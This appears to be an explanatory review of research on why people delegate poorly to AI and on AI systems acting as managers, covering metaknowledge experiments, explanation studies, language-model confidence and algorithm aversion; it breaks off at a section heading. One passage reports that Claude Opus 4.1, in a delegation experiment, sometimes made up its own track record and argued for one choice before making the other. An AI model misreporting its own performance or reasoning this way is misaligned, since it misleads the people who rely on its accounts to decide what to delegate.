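# Why people struggle to delegate tasks to AI and hesitate to accept a humanlike AI as leader

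## What delegating to an AI and being led by one involve

A person who delegates to an AI gives it a task, such as booking a trip or sorting loan applications, and treats the result as their own. Some AI systems now lead people by assigning shifts, scoring work or helping to set bonuses, and people follow their instructions. Both arrangements matter more now that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Since 2025, according to *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), publicly available AI agents (language models with access to tools) have run code, browsed the web and worked for hours on a single goal. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily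 life.

### Delegation, advice and joint work

Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, follow the information-systems researchers Baird and Maruping in defining delegation as "the transfer of rights and responsibilities for task execution and outcomes to ...". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that delegation requires transferring authority and responsibility, and accountability with them, rather than only splitting a job into parts.

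That fits delegation between people better than delegation to software. Nobody can discipline a program or take it to court, so much of the responsibility returns to whoever delegated the task. A working definition for AI is therefore narrower. Delegation means handing a task, or one instance of it, to another agent whose result then counts as one's own. If a shop manager lets an AI reply to a customer, for example, the reply counts as the manager's.

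Unlike someone delegating a task, a person taking an AI's advice sees its answer, judges whether it looks right, and still makes the decision. In the delegation experiments in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019), people chose whether to do a task themselves or pass it to the AI without seeing its solution. Someone delegating therefore has to predict whether they or the AI is more likely to get the task right, though they may check the work later.

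People treat delegating to an AI and being led by one differently. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the US and UK three chatbots that gave advice on everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. For new tasks, participants then chose which of the three, if any, they would want to give them advice, write a message for them to check, or act in their place. They turned down all three in 12% of choices about getting advice and 38% of choices about having a chatbot act for them, so even for acting, most choices went to one of the chatbots. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures measure stated willingness.

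Between advice and full delegation lies a wide band of joint work. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, distinguish four arrangements:

- the person works alone;
- the person leads and the AI helps when needed;
- the AI leads and asks the person for suggestions or confirmation;
- the AI does everything once it has the task.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use a similar ladder, but they ask what current agents could technically do. The person only assigns the task and accepts the result on the top rung. On the next rung down, an agent completes large parts of the task, but a person must still perform an essential step or correct the work before anyone uses it. They had two language models rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. They classed about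 35.2% of the world's working time as at least partly delegable and 2.5% as fully delegable, so a person would still have to review or finish most of the work that an AI can take on.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño distinguish delegation, which they say measures "a change of owner", from speed. A radiologist may write a report much faster with a model but still have to read the images and sign. An agent with access to both the bank statement and the ledger can reconcile them from start to finish, while a chatbot that could only talk saved little time on that job.

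Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults and found that they often favoured what the researchers call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work and a person reviews it, approves it or makes the final decision.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in a passage that reappears in *Adopting AI* (2023), use the word "delegation" only for a division of labour that someone makes while the work is going on. If a designer fixed the division beforehand, it is part of the system. Under this definition, an office worker doesn't delegate to a spam filter, because the email provider had already decided that the filter would sort the mail.

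### Whole tasks and single cases

A person can delegate a task to an AI entirely or decide case by case. Deciding case by case can give better results even when the AI is better on average. Suppose an AI reads 90 of 100 invoices correctly and a clerk reads 80, but the clerk would correctly read 6 of the 10 that the AI gets wrong. Giving the clerk those 6 and the AI the rest yields 96 correct readings. In general, assigning each invoice to whoever is more likely to read it correctly is expected to do at least as well as assigning them all to the better reader. It is expected to do better whenever the clerk is more likely to be right on some invoices and the AI on others.

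Guggenberger and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening program from the company Vara that classifies the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. Together, the program and radiologists missed fewer cancers (higher sensitivity) and raised fewer false alarms (higher specificity) than either did alone. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), people decided what to delegate instead. The 240 participants looked at facts about a person, such as education and occupation, and chose each time whether to judge that person's income themselves or leave it to an AI.

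But somebody has to know which 6 invoices to keep, which raises the first of two puzzles. In experiments on classifying images, Fügener and colleagues found that an AI and people together could beat the AI alone, but only when the AI, rather than the people, chose which images to pass on. The people delegated badly even though they showed little or no reluctance to use the AI and diligently followed a delegation rule when the researchers taught them one.

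### The functions of a leader

Here, an AI leader is an AI system that assigns work to people, evaluates them, gives them feedback or decides their rewards, whether or not it has a title or a place on the organisation chart. Much of the evidence concerns algorithmic management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines this in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) as software, with or without AI, that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally did. In an OECD employer survey, 90% of US managers said their firm had adopted at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Some of these tools are quite modest, so the figures don't show how many firms have an AI leader.

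Leadership is easier to discuss once it is in pieces. A leader

- assigns work and sets schedules;
- monitors how the work is going;
- evaluates the people who do it;
- gives them feedback;
- rewards or sanctions them;
- answers for the results.

Software already performs most of these functions somewhere, except answering for results. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), by the association CEC European Managers, lists algorithms that allocate tasks, set schedules, measure output, rank performance and trigger rewards or sanctions. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) treats who decides and who answers for the outcome as separate questions, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) places responsibility with the people and organisations that set up, run and oversee the system. An AI can therefore make decisions while people and organisations remain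 responsible for the results.

An AI can perform one of these functions without performing the others. The screening program assigns work by sending mammograms to a radiologist, but nothing in the account suggests that it grades the radiologist or sets anyone's pay. We may therefore learn little about AI that decides who gets a raise from findings about AI that assigns tasks.

### One AI, two roles in an office

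In an invented example, Ines handles disputed invoices at a wholesale firm. At nine she asks the office AI to draft replies to three customers who refuse to pay. One draft offers a discount that the firm doesn't give, so she deletes it and writes her own. She sends the other two with small changes. At two the same AI divides the week's new disputes among Ines and five colleagues and records how long each of them took on the last batch. On Friday it sends her a paragraph about the tone of her letters, with a score that counts towards her bonus.

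Her position changes between morning and afternoon, even though the software stays the same. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, describe this kind of difference in terms of authority and accountability. They interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management about the systems those workers used every day. Authority refers to who issues the decision that counts, and accountability refers to who must justify it, explain it or live with its consequences.

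In the morning Ines has both. The AI proposes and she decides, and she is responsible if a letter causes trouble. In the afternoon the AI makes the decision. Her head of department might overrule it, but Ines would have to make a case for that, whereas she can go along with the decision without explaining herself. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the system had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

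When an AI is given authority over work, people are still held accountable for the results. If the AI gives Ines the eleven hardest disputes and her replies go out late, the angry customers still call her. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch accountability-authority asymmetry, and they saw it most clearly among bankers whose software approved or refused loans. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The study had 16 interviews, only five of them in management, so it can show how the mismatch arises but not how common it is.

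Who judges whom also changes. In the morning Ines judges the AI's draft, and nobody sees her clumsy first request. That privacy is part of an AI assistant's appeal. One of the eight graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) liked being able to check things with an AI "privately without anyone judging me". In the afternoon the AI judges Ines's work. Someone who enjoys asking an AI for help because no one is watching has no reason to enjoy having it as a supervisor, because a supervisor's job includes watching.

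Organisations may well ask an AI both to lead people and to take on tasks they delegate. Jünke and Möller (2026) found that people expect automated leadership agents to act as an algorithmic authority, a co-leader, a leader's assistant and an obedient operator within the same organisation, which creates a high risk of role conflict.

### Trust and reliance

Ines follows the afternoon schedule whether or not she thinks well of it. Researchers would say that she relies on the system, which is a behaviour, and would ask separately whether she trusts it, which is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another human. Beliefs about the agent feed the attitude, which shapes an intention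 that may or may not lead to action.

People don't always use a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The students in the study by Pal and colleagues trusted teaching assistants more than AI but took more of their questions to the AI, which was available at two in the morning and didn't make them feel stupid. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI but not how much they trusted it. Researchers therefore can't use a trust questionnaire to establish what people do, and they can learn little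 about what people think from usage figures.

The second puzzle depends on this distinction. Most people say they don't want an AI in charge, as in a Quinnipiac University poll question about AI supervisors, yet many already work at firms where software performs some of a supervisor's functions, according to the OECD's count. Both can be true because employees seldom choose the scheduling system. Perhaps some don't think of it as a boss, although one crew member at a chain told Lee and colleagues, "It's like a new manager."

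### What makes an AI humanlike

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, intentions or feelings to something that isn't human. It happens in the observer. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) separates it from anthropomorphic cues, the features of a system that invite it. A humanlike AI is one with such features. They include

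- a name, an avatar, a face or a body;
- a voice, with its intonation and its hesitations;
- gestures, emojis or a sign that the system is "typing";
- a conversational manner, including talk about itself, its feelings or its relationship with the user;
- a human role, such as coach or colleague.

Designers add many humanlike features on purpose, to make people comfortable or keep them engaged. But *AI Automatons* (2025) notes that fluent language alone can make a system seem human, even if nobody intended it. So an office chatbot with no face is already somewhat humanlike, and studies of humanlike features usually compare systems that have more of them with systems that have fewer. People may also think a system can plan without thinking it can feel.

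A human appearance might help or hurt an AI leader. *Leading by Algorithm* (Juenke, Khosrawi-Rad and colleagues, 2025) includes avatars and a human veto in its collected requirements for automated leadership agents. But *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* warns that stereotypes about human leaders may carry over to artificial ones.

The claim that people are reluctant to work under any AI needs different evidence from the claim that they are reluctant to work under a humanlike one. Researchers can test the first by presenting the same instruction or appraisal as coming from either a person or an AI. Testing whether a face increases the reluctance requires comparing two AI leaders that differ only in the face. An experiment comparing a talking robot with a human manager may show that people prefer the manager, but not whether they would have liked the robot better as plain text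 on a screen. The workers who spoke to Lee and colleagues complained about assignments they couldn't contest and the loss of conversations with managers, all of which could result from a system with no name, face or voice.

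## How poor self-assessment spoils delegation

To delegate well, people have to judge their own abilities as well as the AI's. Metaknowledge is the ability to judge which tasks one can do correctly. Psychologists usually study it as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. It is separate from skill. For example, a quiz player may answer most questions correctly and still feel as sure of the wrong answers as of the right ones.

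Fügener and colleagues, whose participants delegated badly even though they were willing to use the AI, set out three conditions for delegation to beat the better party working alone:

- the person and the AI have complementary abilities, so that each gets some cases right that the other gets wrong;
- whoever delegates recognises which cases those are;
- they act on this and give each case to the party better suited to it.

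Knowing something about the other party helps with recognising the cases, but Fügener and colleagues think that knowing one's own ability matters most.

### When to delegate a single case

People should delegate a case when the AI is more likely than they are to get it right. Fügener and colleagues use a simpler rule that requires only self-knowledge, in which people handle the cases they are certain about and delegate the rest. This works because delegating a case that a person would get wrong can't make the result worse, however bad the AI is.

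In the earlier invoice example, the clerk reads 80 of 100 correctly, the AI reads 90, and the best division of the work between them gives 96. If the clerk knew exactly which 80 she reads correctly, she could reach 96 by keeping those and delegating the other 20, of which the AI would read 16 correctly. She wouldn't need to know which invoices the AI misreads.

The general formula is

Team accuracy = (1 − d) × k + d × m

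where d is the share of cases the person delegates, k is the person's accuracy on the cases they keep, and m is the AI's accuracy on the cases it receives. For the clerk with perfect metaknowledge, this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If she instead delegated 20 invoices at random, it would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. She delegates the same number either way, but choosing blindly costs 14 correct readings.

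Compared with doing everything herself, her gain is d × (m − h), where h is the accuracy she would have had on the invoices she gave away. Neither expression includes the AI's overall average, because the result depends on how well the AI does on the invoices she gives it, and those may be unusually hard.

### The image experiments

Fügener and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2018 with 449 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person classified 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each photograph, they chose among ten classes, such as breeds of dog, and saw 13 example pictures of each class. They earned five cents for each correct answer. The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, then one of the best image classifiers.

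One group worked alone. Another had an extra button that passed the image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy from the start but never saw its answers, and earned the five cents whenever the AI was right.

The researchers also let the AI delegate. The classifier gave each possible answer a score, which can be read as the estimated chance that the answer is correct. If the highest score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, the AI passed the image to a person.

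| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division | 89.9% |

The last row counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right, and it shows that each got some images right that the other got wrong. People who could delegate did only slightly better than people who couldn't, and the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.12). They would have scored three points higher if they had delegated every image. When the AI delegated to people, accuracy rose 10 points above the AI's own, out of a possible 12.9. The AI also gained from weak partners, and only 3 of its 146 pairings with a person did worse than the AI alone.

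To see why people chose so badly, Fügener and colleagues sorted the images by how many people working alone had got them right. On the 59 easier images, which at least 70% of people got right, participants delegated more often as the images became harder. On the 41 harder images, difficulty made no difference to how often they delegated, so their choices were no better than random. According to the lines that the researchers fitted to the data, people delegated about 2% of the time on an image that everyone gets right, about 18% on one that 70% get right, and about 17% on one that only 20% get right.

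### Why a good rule helped so little

There were three plausible explanations. People might not know which images they would get wrong, they might not have thought of a sensible strategy, or they might not want to use the AI. The researchers ran a second experiment, with 453 new participants, to try to distinguish between these explanations. Everyone rated their certainty about each image from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated 1 to 3. The computer applied that rule automatically for the third group.

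| Group | Share of images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who heard the rule mostly followed it, and delegated more than twice as many images as people who hadn't, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain poor delegation. Yet accuracy rose by only two or three points, and neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. Only the enforced rule led to significantly higher accuracy than free choice, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.048).

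People under the enforced rule reported higher certainty than the others however difficult the image was, which hints at reluctance. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some of them may have answered 4 to stop the computer from taking the image away. Overall, though, the researchers blame a lack of metaknowledge. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, the published version of this work, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) call this lack an unconscious trait, unlike reluctance. A person can decide to try AI despite disliking it, but won't notice anything to correct when confidently wrong about a photograph.

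The certainty ratings show what people did and didn't know. In the free-choice group, people got the following shares of the images they kept right:

| Certainty | Accuracy | Difference from the AI's 77% average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 34 points worse |
| 2 | 52% | 25 points worse |
| 3 | 68% | 9 points worse |
| 4 | 87% | 10 points better |

People had some sense of their own ability, since they were right twice as often when certain as when very unsure. But the enforced rule worked less well than these figures predict. People under that rule kept 66.5% of the images. If they got 87% of those right and the AI got 77% of the rest, the team should have reached 0.665 × 0.87 + 0.335 × 0.77, or about 84%, but it reached 77.5%.

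That result may reflect the AI's poor accuracy on the images people delegated. If people got 87% of their kept images right, the formula implies that the AI got only about 59% of the delegated ones right. This estimate is rough because the 87% comes from the free-choice group. If some people inflated their ratings to keep images, their accuracy on those images would have been lower. If it was 80%, the AI's accuracy on delegated images would be about 73%, still below its average.

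This is probably because many photographs are hard for both people and the AI, for example when the animal is small or half-hidden. If the AI was right on only 59% of the images that people rated 3, delegating those images made the results worse, since people got 68% of them right themselves.

This weakens one step of Fügener and colleagues' argument. Some of the disappointment with the enforced rule may come from the rule itself, which compared people's accuracy with the AI's average over all images, rather than from people's poor judgment of themselves. Later work is consistent with this. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, used experimental data on image classification to work out the best division of labour when human time is limited. They found that the AI should classify relatively easy images alone and assist people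 on images where the two perform about equally. People should classify relatively difficult images without the AI, which is nearly the opposite of handing over whatever feels hard.

Comparing certainty with difficulty directly gives better evidence of poor metaknowledge. In the free-choice group, differences in accuracy explained about 65% of the variation in average certainty among the easier images but only 1% among the harder ones. These are averages over many people, though, and could hide good individual decisions, such as a spaniel breeder keeping an image of a spaniel that most people misidentify rather than delegating it. It seems safe to conclude that people know their limits too poorly to sort hard cases well. But they seem to have some idea which hard cases they can do, since accuracy rose from 43% to 68% between the lowest rating and the third.

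### How far the result carries

The 87% should also be treated with care because nobody in the experiment actually received images from the AI. The people in that group classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers would have counted. The calculation doesn't show whether real workers who got only the AI's leftovers would find them more interesting, as Fügener and colleagues hope, or get tired of classifying blurry images all day.

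The task was narrow, too. It required no special training, each image had one correct answer among ten, and each mistake cost five cents. The classifier was also well suited to delegating because its confidence scores matched its accuracy overall. On average, it gave its best answer a 76.9% chance of being right, and it got 77 of the 100 images right.

Fügener and colleagues also tested whether the method depends on a strong AI. In January 2021 they repeated the comparison with lower-resolution images, on which the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people working alone reached 48%. If the AI had passed the images it scored below 0.5 to people, the team's accuracy would have risen to about 63%. With almost any threshold, the team would have been more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. So an AI with mediocre accuracy can still delegate usefully if its scores separate its good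 answers from its bad ones.

A much stronger AI changes the problem differently. Suppose the clerk now has 1,000 invoices, reads 800 of them correctly, and can always read 60% of those the AI gets wrong. The table uses invented numbers to compare the AI alone with a clerk with perfect metaknowledge and with one who keeps 200 invoices at random.

| AI alone | Clerk with perfect metaknowledge | Clerk who keeps 200 at random |
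|---|---|---|
| 700 | 880 | 720 |
| 900 | 960 | 880 |
| 990 | 996 | 952 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 960 |

Perfect metaknowledge adds 180 correct readings to what the weakest AI manages alone, but only 6 when the AI reads 990 invoices correctly. Keeping the wrong tasks does more harm as the AI improves. A clerk who keeps 200 invoices at random adds 20 correct readings to the weakest AI's total but takes 40 away from a perfect AI's.

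By that point she can delegate everything as long as she knows that the AI is almost always right, even if she doesn't know which invoices she reads well. Metaknowledge matters most while the AI still makes many mistakes that the person could avoid. It can still matter later if the few remaining errors are expensive, for example if the six invoices are for a million euros each.

### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

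In *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?*, written for a general audience, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) argued that delegating to machines is a skill that schools and universities can and should teach. Their later experiment was not very encouraging. In February 2021, they had 289 people classify 100 images each and, after every image, showed about half of them their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. The people who got this feedback delegated 12.4% of images and were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% in the other group. Neither difference was significant. Accuracy was low in both groups, which the researchers attributed to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic. More attentive people might have learned something from the feedback.

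Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues had more success with a different approach in *Knowing (Not) to Know*. They showed people how the AI reasons, rather than telling them how well they were doing, and measured whether this changed how people assessed themselves.

In one study, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four apartments from eight facts, such as living space and year of construction. A prediction counted as correct if it came within 10% of the real price, and the ten agents with the most correct predictions won €50 each. For each apartment, the agents chose whether to use their own prediction or the AI's, without seeing the AI's prediction or knowing how accurate it was.

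About half the agents first saw charts of the AI's general logic, and the rest saw none. The charts used Shapley additive explanations, a common method for estimating how much each fact raises or lowers a prediction. One chart showed that the AI predicted higher prices for very old and very new apartments than for those from the 1960s.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
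| Predictions agents expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Predictions they got right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overestimation of themselves | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments they kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error overall | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents who saw explanations were significantly less sure of themselves, but they did not predict prices significantly better or rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than the other agents did. Von Zahn and colleagues estimate that better self-assessment accounted for about 23% of the increase in delegation and 38% of the improvement on the apartments that agents kept. Agents who saw explanations also trusted the AI somewhat more, which helped to explain why they delegated more often, but not why they chose better which apartments to delegate.

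The charts don't seem to have simply taught the agents about prices. For one of the four apartments, agents had to choose whether to delegate before seeing any facts about it, so they had no basis for judging their chances. If they had learned to price apartments, their predictions for the ones they kept should have improved here too, but they didn't. This evidence is limited, since each agent had only one such apartment.

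The gain is large, but it may not have required much fine judgment. If the AI had made all the predictions, the average error would have been €113,524, far below what agents achieved even with explanations. Perfect sorting would have reduced it to €92,450. For agents without explanations, delegating everything would therefore have removed about €222,000 of error, and choosing perfectly which apartments to keep would have removed only about €21,000 more. Like the clerk with a nearly perfect AI, these agents mostly needed to learn to keep very few apartments, and explanations moved them part of the way.

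In April 2025 the researchers tested a task on which people and AI were more evenly matched. They recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance to predict whether borrowers had repaid loans, and analysed the answers of the 152 who had paid attention. Each participant divided 30 loans between themselves and an AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports smaller effects in the same direction. Explanations cut overestimation from 11.8 points to 4.2, raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1%, and raised the accuracy of the combined predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%.

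This second study also measured people's confidence in each loan decision, which shows whether they can tell which decisions they got right. Someone can judge their overall ability accurately and still be unable to do this. For example, a loan officer may correctly expect to get two of three loans right, but be equally sure about one right answer and the wrong one, and unsure about the other right one. Knowing her overall ability won't help her choose which loan to delegate.

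| | Accuracy in an earlier test | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans people usually judge correctly | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Other loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Without explanations, the professionals' accuracy was 34 points higher on loans that people usually judge correctly than on loans where people do worse than chance, but their confidence was only about 2 points higher. This is much the same failure as with the photographs, though these people were judging cases from their own industry. Explanations widened the confidence gap to about 5 points, which led people to delegate more of the loans they judged badly, but most of the problem remained.

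Explanations worked mainly by showing people that the AI's approach differed from their own. Participants who reported a difference lost confidence, while the confidence of those who reported a similar approach hardly changed. This comparison relies on participants' own answers rather than random assignment, but it fits the idea that surprise makes people doubt themselves.

An explanation can surprise people even when they are right and the model is wrong. Suppose a loan model had learned that florists don't repay, because a few florists in its data went bankrupt in the same bad year. Its charts would contradict an officer who knows better, and she might start delegating loans she judges well. Von Zahn and colleagues warn about explanations that reflect accidental patterns like this. Their experiments used models that predicted reasonably well, so they don't show how often this would happen.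 Sound explanations can also lower people's confidence too far. On loans that people usually judge correctly, the professionals already underrated their own judgment, and the explanations made them underrate it further.

### Do language models change the picture?

The classifier from 2018 could delegate well because its scores were informative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same approach works for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The study used 1,586 questions that involved reading long texts, checking facts, applying expert knowledge and spotting deception, and collected answers from more than 420 non-experts. Both the model and the people gave confidence ratings, and a rule then chose whose answer to use.

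On the questions set aside for testing, the model alone got 68.9% right and people, by majority vote, got 49.9%. The best rule for combining the two got 69.3%, a gain over the model alone too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between them would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. The rules achieved almost none of that gain because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the questions about deception, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

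The larger gap in ability played some part here, since people who are 19 points worse than the AI have less to contribute. Specialists might have correctly answered more of the questions that require specialist knowledge. Even so, GPT-5-mini captured only about a twentieth of the available gain, whereas in 2018 the old classifier, with a partner only five points worse, captured most of the gain available to it. The finding that AI delegates better than people do evidently applied to one classifier and its scores, and other AI systems may lack metaknowledge much as people do.

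Language models can also be inconsistent when deciding whether to delegate. In one experiment in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model could answer a question itself or delegate it to a teammate. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, reported the teammate's record fairly accurately when explaining its choices, but sometimes made up its own record. It also sometimes argued for one choice and then made the other.

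A trivia tournament offers some of the closest evidence on how people delegate to language models. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced quiz players into nine teams with AI teammates built mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. A moderator read clues that became steadily easier, and whoever buzzed first had to answer at once. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut all its members out of the question. The players couldn't see what an AI was about to answer, but between questions they could mute it for the rest of the game.

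Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too eagerly and lost points its AIs would have won. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, while 73% came too late, often after the AI had already lost points. The 18% that came too early missed the best moment by more, almost ten questions in a game of twenty.

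This result is more hopeful than the one from 2018, but the experiments differed in ways that probably favoured the quiz players. The players were experts, talked to one another between questions, and watched their AIs succeed and fail. They also made a single decision for the rest of a game, and that decision depends mostly on how good the AI is overall. In the photograph experiment, people had to make a hundred separate judgments about their own knowledge.

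In one round, teams answered first and then saw suggestions from two AIs, so they had to weigh their own knowledge against the AIs'. The conference version of *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that when one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 60.7% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this, apparently because they were surer of their first answer.

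Using a language model may itself make self-assessment harder. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. On average, they got about 13 right, three more than a comparable group without AI, but overestimated their score by four. People who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern even when accurate self-assessment earned them money.

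Participants in these studies had to consult ChatGPT on every problem and then give their own answer, so none of them delegated anything. But the studies suggest how people might lose track of what they can do alone. After a month of writing reports with an AI, a person has seen plenty of good reports but has little evidence of which parts they could have written without it. If they take too much credit, they will later keep tasks they should hand over.

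Being good at the task doesn't solve this. In *Know Thyself*, Taudien, Walzner and colleagues (2024) gave 51 people advice from an AI and measured their metacognitive efficiency, which is roughly how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, given their skill. Better performers needed higher metacognitive efficiency to benefit from the advice. That makes sense, since someone who is usually right has more right answers to lose by wrongly deferring to the AI. The study was small and exploratory, and it concerned advice rather than delegation.

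Each decision to delegate matters more when an agent works alone for hours. Someone who asks an agent to prepare a market analysis has to judge in advance a long series of steps, some of which they may never have done themselves, whereas delegating a photograph requires a judgment about only that photograph. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that such long tasks may demand more self-monitoring than short ones, because people get fewer chances to step in and more depends on their initial request.

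## What people believe the AI can do

Someone who judges her own ability perfectly can still delegate badly if she misjudges the AI. Suppose the invoice clerk knows that she reads 60% of smudged invoices correctly. The AI would read 90% of them correctly, but she believes it would manage only 40%, so she reads them all herself.

Seeing her own mistakes can correct a clerk's overconfidence, but if she underrates the AI, she needs to see how well it does. For example, the charts that made estate agents doubt their own price predictions did not significantly change how accurate they thought the AI was.

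### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion means relying less on an algorithm than on a person of equal or lower accuracy, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term. In its experiments, some people first watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or on a human's. People who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

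Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake. Some loss of confidence after a mistake is reasonable, but the difference is a bias, and it could lead people to rely on the less accurate forecaster. In one of the two areas tested, human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm, according to a passage quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

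Other researchers use the term more loosely. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some reserve it for cases where the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), it means rejecting an algorithm's correct advice about how to identify an aeroplane. The rejection rate was about 45% both among the general public and at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups made this error more often than they accepted wrong advice. But people who reject an algorithm's advice might also have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

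*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) gave people identical advice under two labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both labels were truthful, because the algorithm averaged other people's earlier guesses.

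The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

When people guessed a weight, received advice and guessed again, they moved an average of 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation, and found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and predicted romantic attraction. They also asked researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to rely more on advice from other people.

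But even the 45% group would have done better to move much further toward the advice, which averaged the guesses of 415 people and was almost exactly right.

The 2015 and 2019 findings are compatible because the people in the weight experiment had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier experiments who hadn't seen the algorithm perform also chose it more often than the human. So people may start with a good opinion of an algorithm but lose that opinion too quickly once they see the algorithm err.

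The choices also differed, because a person weighing advice can move partway toward it, whereas a person delegating has to choose between two parties, often including themselves. Logg and colleagues found that people's appreciation of algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

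Delegation at work is therefore more like the situations that produce aversion. An accountant who has used an AI for a month has seen its mistakes, has her own way of doing the job and must decide whether to do it herself or give it to the AI. But aversion can't explain every failure to delegate well, since the people who sorted photographs badly showed little reluctance to use the AI.

### Which tasks people would give to an AI

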